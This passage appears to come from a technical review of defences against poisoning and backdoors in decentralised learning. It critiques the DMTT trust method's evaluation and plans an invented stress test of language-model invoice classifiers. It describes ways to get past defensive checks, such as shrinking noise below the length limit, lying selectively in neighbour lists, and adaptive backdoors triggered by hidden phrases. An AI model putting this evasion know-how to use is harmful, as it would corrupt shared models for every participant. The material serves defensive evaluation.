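where $s$ is the model's compatibility, $T$ the trust in the peer's claims, $p$ the link's reliability and $c$ the communication cost. Half of the possible score therefore has nothing to do with the model. Suppose an honest peer has a compatibility of 0.8, a trust of 0.5 and an unreliable link (0.6), while an attacker has a compatibility of 0.55, a trust of 1 and a perfect link. If communication costs nothing, the honest peer scores 0.59 and the attacker 0.72. An attacker can improve its rank just by reporting its links truthfully and staying online.

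### Lies about the network

A peer can invent links or hide real ones to influence which agents others contact. Nesterenko and Tixeuil proved in *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* that, without cryptography, no method can reliably map a network with less connectivity than the route-recording method needs.

Mobile devices with few links often can't meet this requirement, so DMTT gives each reported link a confidence instead of trying to establish the whole map. A claim from peer $j$ that has travelled $h_j$ steps gets a weight of $T_j e^{-\xi h_j}$, where $\xi$ sets how quickly distant claims lose weight. The confidence is the total weight of the claims that the link exists, divided by the total weight of all claims about it. If two neighbours with trust 0.9 and 0.8 confirm a link and three liars with trust 0.02 deny it, the confidence is 1.70 / 1.76 ≈ 0.97.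 If the liars are new and still have a trust of 0.5, the confidence is only 0.53. The weighting therefore depends on the agent already knowing which peers lie.

A lying peer can avoid detection by mixing true and false claims. Vaishnav and colleagues argue that DMTT's uncertainty penalty limits such a peer's influence, but with their settings the penalty would never apply. It starts when uncertainty exceeds 0.3, and a peer that supplies one piece of evidence per round eventually has an uncertainty of at most 0.15, however it mixes truth and lies. The peer could lie in two rounds out of three without its trust falling below about 0.30, which is above the limit of 0.25.

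Malicious agents can also interfere with how agents find peers. *AUPE* (2026) describes this problem in peer sampling, where agents find partners by passing on the identities of agents they know. Malicious agents can keep recommending one another. In an Eclipse attack, known from Bitcoin, they control all of an honest agent's connections. That agent then receives no good models, even if its tests still reject every bad one.

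The DMTT experiments didn't include this attack. Every simulated agent calculated the true links from a shared random seed, so a false claim could lower trust in the agent that made it but couldn't make an honest agent lose contact with its real neighbours.

### DMTT's results

Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 agents that learned to recognise physical activities from sensor data. Between 10% and 80% of the agents were malicious. The malicious agents sent false lists of their neighbours and models with heavy random noise. Each experiment ran for 50 rounds with three random seeds, and the accuracies below are averages over honest agents in the last ten rounds. The first dataset, UCI HAR, has six activities.

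| Malicious agents | Training alone | DMTT | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 0.92 | 0.960 | 0.77 to 0.89 (10 to 30%) |
| 30% | About 0.92 | 0.936 | As above |
| 40 to 60% | About 0.92 | 0.880 to 0.907 | 0.734 to 0.819 |
| 70% | About 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.862 | 0.805 to 0.942, depending on the seed |
| 80% | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.927 |

The paper's abstract claims that DMTT beats the local-only baseline on both datasets at every share of malicious agents, but in the paper's results DMTT did not beat it on UCI HAR from 40% upwards. The gap at 70% is uncertain because DMTT's results varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.061). The gap at 50% is clearer, since DMTT scored 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.018. DMTT still degraded far less than plain averaging, which never scored above 0.22.

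On the second dataset, PAMAP2, which has twelve activities, DMTT stayed above 0.829 at every share. Vaishnav and colleagues report that it always did better than training alone, which scored between 0.823 and 0.873. Plain averaging stayed near the chance level of 0.083.

BALANCE fell to 0.147 on UCI HAR with 60% malicious agents and never exceeded 0.170 on PAMAP2. UBAR reached 0.894 on PAMAP2 with 10% malicious agents but dropped to chance at 70%. These results are surprising, because both rules compare models by distance and the noisy models were extremely far away. BALANCE should have rejected them all, and UBAR should have preferred any honest neighbour. The simulated communication range gave each agent about ten honest neighbours even at 80%. The implementations may be responsible, for example in how BALANCE handles the case where no neighbour passes. Krum's result at 80% is also odd,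 because it matched training alone exactly on every seed, which suggests that the agents were keeping their own models.

The measurements may also slightly favour DMTT. Each agent had on average about 74 examples from UCI HAR and held out 20% of them, or about 15, for testing. The paper's formula for the overhead of checking peers refers to this test set, so DMTT may have chosen its imports using the same examples that measured its accuracy. That would have given it an advantage over agents that trained alone.

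### What the attack tested

The noise was easy to catch. The network for UCI HAR has about 178,000 parameters. With common starting values, its parameter vector has a length of about 11, and DMTT's limit would be about 55. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 has a length of about 10 × √178,000 ≈ 4,200. An attacker could have passed the length check by reducing the standard deviation to about 0.13.

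The false neighbour lists also favoured the defence. Each lying agent listed only the other malicious agents, so it always failed DMTT's self-inclusion check, which counts a contradiction whenever a peer exchanges messages with the receiver but leaves the receiver off its list. An attacker could pass this check by including the receiver and lying about everyone else.

Vaishnav and colleagues report that malicious models had no weight in any round. In the first rounds the agents had little evidence about who was lying, so the length check or the compatibility score must have excluded most of the malicious models. Since those models had no weight, poison can't explain why DMTT did worse than training alone on UCI HAR. The more likely cause is that agents averaged in honest models that didn't suit their data.

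No experiment removed a layer of the defence. Vaishnav and colleagues varied four settings, including the trust limit and the forgetting factor, and accuracy changed by at most 0.005. They take this as evidence that DMTT needs little tuning, but the result would be the same if another check had already rejected every noisy model and the trust scores had no effect. The experiments may not have tested the weighting of witnesses' claims, since the description of the implemented round mentions only the self-inclusion check as evidence for trust.

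They didn't test backdoors or liars that adapt to the defence either. A peer that reports its links truthfully and sends an accurate but backdoored model of ordinary length would pass all three checks. If the receiver keeps five peers with similar scores, this peer would supply about 10% of the receiver's new model each round. The appendix contains proofs and a ten-agent comparison of the simulation with separately running processes.

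The proofs guarantee almost nothing in that case, because their upper bound on the average squared gradient is too high. The bound includes the term $8\rho^2/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is at least the malicious weight times the greatest length a malicious model can have. With a weight of 1%, a length of 55 and the experiments' learning rate of 0.01, this term is at least 8 × 0.55² / 0.01² = 24,200.

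### Krum, BALANCE and UBAR against newer backdoors

BALANCE did best in its designers' experiments and worst in those of Vaishnav and colleagues. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) independently compared 13 defences on 20 agents, each with ten neighbours. Three agents (15%) were malicious. The strongest attack, IBA, optimises its trigger instead of using a fixed one. The table shows backdoor success on the worst-affected honest agent. The "Krum" tested here is a variant that averages several selected models.

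| Rule | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, different data | Photos, similar data | Photos, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5% | 84% | 78% | 79% |
| BALANCE | 47% | 57% | 73% | 86% |
| UBAR | 5% | 40% | 72% | 81% |

None of the 13 defences kept IBA below 67% on the photos. Of Krum, BALANCE and UBAR, UBAR did best on traffic signs with different data, but its least accurate honest agent got only 83% of ordinary signs right, compared with 92% for Krum and 91% for BALANCE.

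In Fang and colleagues' original tests, an older backdoor had succeeded only 1% of the time against BALANCE. The new attack is one reason for the difference. Another may be that Fang and colleagues started all agents from the same model, while Bouchiha and colleagues started each from a different one. Models with different starting points are farther apart, which makes it harder to set a distance limit that separates honest models from poisoned ones.

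The ranking of the defences also depended on the network. When Bouchiha and colleagues tested an older attack on UCI HAR, UBAR suppressed the backdoor on all six networks, but BALANCE left it active for more than 50 rounds on the four with many shortcuts. Without a defence, the backdoor's peak success rate ranged from 65% in a network of 50 agents with ten neighbours each to 98% in a ring.

Even routine training settings can change how well a defence works. With FLAME, a defence from federated learning, the backdoor success rate on traffic signs was 51% when agents trained on batches of 16 images and 10% with batches of 64. An operator should therefore test a defence with the collective's own training settings too.

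### A 20-agent example

Suppose 20 companies each run an agent that sorts invoices into genuine and suspicious. All the agents use the same base language model. Each trains an adapter on its company's invoices and exchanges it with six neighbours in every round. The operators assume that up to three companies are hostile and want the agents to classify suspicious invoices as genuine when they contain a hidden phrase.

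The companies exchange signing keys at the start, which takes about half a day each. This keeps out strangers and extra identities, so the remaining danger is a hostile member or an intruder on a member's machine. To defend against its peers, each agent also tests incoming adapters on recent invoices, tries suspicious phrases on them, limits how far imports can move its parameters, and keeps a record on each peer.

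A training run has ten rounds. If each agent trains for half an hour per round on one graphics processor (GPU), a run takes 100 GPU-hours. Testing 120 incoming adapters per round at two minutes each adds 40. These figures and all the results below are invented to show how the operators might decide.

### Begin with training alone

The operators first compare three setups without attackers: training alone, sharing without defences, and sharing with all four layers. Three seeds of each take 1,020 GPU-hours.

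The tests should use each company's real invoices. Vaishnav and colleagues created differences between agents by randomly varying how much data from each activity an agent received. Fang and colleagues instead gave each of the 30 people in the UCI HAR data their own agent, which preserves differences in how people move. Randomly mixing the companies' invoices would hide their different suppliers and layouts. Labelling 500 test invoices per company, at one minute each, would take the collective about 170 hours of staff time.

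Suppose that, when nobody attacks, average accuracy is 88% for agents working alone, 94% when they share without defences and 92% when they share with them. The defences lower accuracy by two points, but sharing still gives a four-point gain over working alone. However, the agents at two companies with unusual suppliers do three points worse than they would alone. The operators let these two agents send adapters without importing any, so the agents miss any benefit they might have gained from importing later.

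### Look at the worst-off agent

Averaging attack success across agents can hide a backdoor that works on one of them. If a backdoor works 2% of the time on each of 16 honest agents and 90% of the time on the seventeenth, the average is about 7%. Fang and colleagues and Bouchiha and colleagues therefore report the highest attack success on any honest agent. Evaluations should likewise report the lowest accuracy of any honest agent, and compare each agent's accuracy with what it achieves by learning alone.

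The operators test each agent on 300 suspicious invoices with the trigger, then retest the worst agent on new invoices because the highest of 17 results will be partly due to chance. The testing takes little computation. They require that a triggered invoice be no more likely to pass than if the agent had trained alone. An agent that trains alone misses 12% of suspicious invoices.

### Attack the defence that is actually in use

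Testing against weak attacks makes defences look better than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 40% used simplistic attacks, and about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that most evaluations keep the attacker's strategy fixed throughout training, although a real attacker could change it after a failure. Attackers can also use several methods at once, and according to *FedGuard* (2025), this weakens defences built for one type of attack.

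The operators try four attacks:

- Random noise, mainly to check that the software works.
- An ordinary backdoor.
- A backdoor trained to pass these particular tests and stay within the limit on movement.
- A mixed attack, in which one member causes general damage while two behave well for five rounds and then send backdoors.

Three seeds of each take 1,680 GPU-hours, and an engineer needs about two weeks to build the third attack. If the noise and the ordinary backdoor fail but the adapted backdoor succeeds 35% of the time on the worst-off agent, the defence does not meet the operators' standard.

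They decide that each agent will also keep an adapter that has never been mixed with imports. An invoice passes automatically only if both adapters classify it as genuine. If only the unmixed adapter flags it, a person checks it. Even a backdoor that worked every time could let through only the fake invoices that the unmixed adapter would have missed, provided the reviewers make no mistakes. The agent must process every invoice twice, and if 3% of a company's 1,000 daily invoices need review, its staff have 30 more to check each day.

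The other layers are still needed alongside the review. If a poisoned adapter classifies many suspicious invoices as genuine, the reviewers have more work and may become careless, so the operators continue to measure attack success before review.

### Change the network and the attackers' positions

Placing attackers at random isn't enough for these tests, as experiments by Pham and colleagues showed. With 20 agents, there are only 1,140 ways to place three attackers, so the operators can calculate Gabrielli and Tolomei's exposure score for each without training a model, and then run the attack from the highest-scoring positions.

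The tests compare three networks in which every agent has six neighbours: random links, a ring with links to the three nearest agents on each side, and four groups of five with two outside links per agent. Each network is tested once with the attackers in random positions and once with them in the worst positions. The earlier attacks already covered the worst positions in the random network, so five tests remain, which take 2,100 GPU-hours in total.

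Suppose the groups reduce the adapted backdoor's highest success rate from 35% to 22%, but also lower average accuracy by one point because skills spread more slowly. The operators accept the loss and use the groups.

### Remove one layer at a time

The operators now repeat the adapted attack four times, removing one layer each time. The attacker must adjust the backdoor for each run, since it no longer has to get past the missing layer. This takes at most 1,680 GPU-hours and a few days of the engineer's time.

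| Layer removed | Highest attack success before review | Worst-off agent, compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2 points better |
| Test on recent invoices | 24% | 5 points worse |
| Phrase test | 61% | 2 points better |
| Limit on movement | 38% | 3 points better |
| Record on peers | 22% | 4 points better |

The test on recent invoices barely affects the backdoor, but without it the worst-off agent imports adapters that don't suit its data. The phrase test and the limit on movement both reduce the backdoor's success, so the operators keep all three.

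The record on peers seems to lower the worst-off agent's accuracy by two points with no benefit. However, the adapted backdoor passes the tests in most rounds, so the record contains few failures. The mixed attack is a fairer trial of the record, because the member that causes general damage should fail the tests repeatedly. Running that attack without the record takes another 420 GPU-hours. If the record makes no difference there either, the operators should remove it to recover the lost accuracy.

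The whole plan takes about 6,900 GPU-hours, while testing every combination of four attacks, three networks, two sets of positions and five versions of the defence would take about 50,000. The smaller plan can miss an attack that is weak in the random network but strong in the groups, so the operators should use some of the GPU-hours saved to repeat all four attacks in the network they have chosen. They should also repeat the baselines and the strongest attack whenever they change the base model, because both the value of sharing and the success of a backdoor may change with it.
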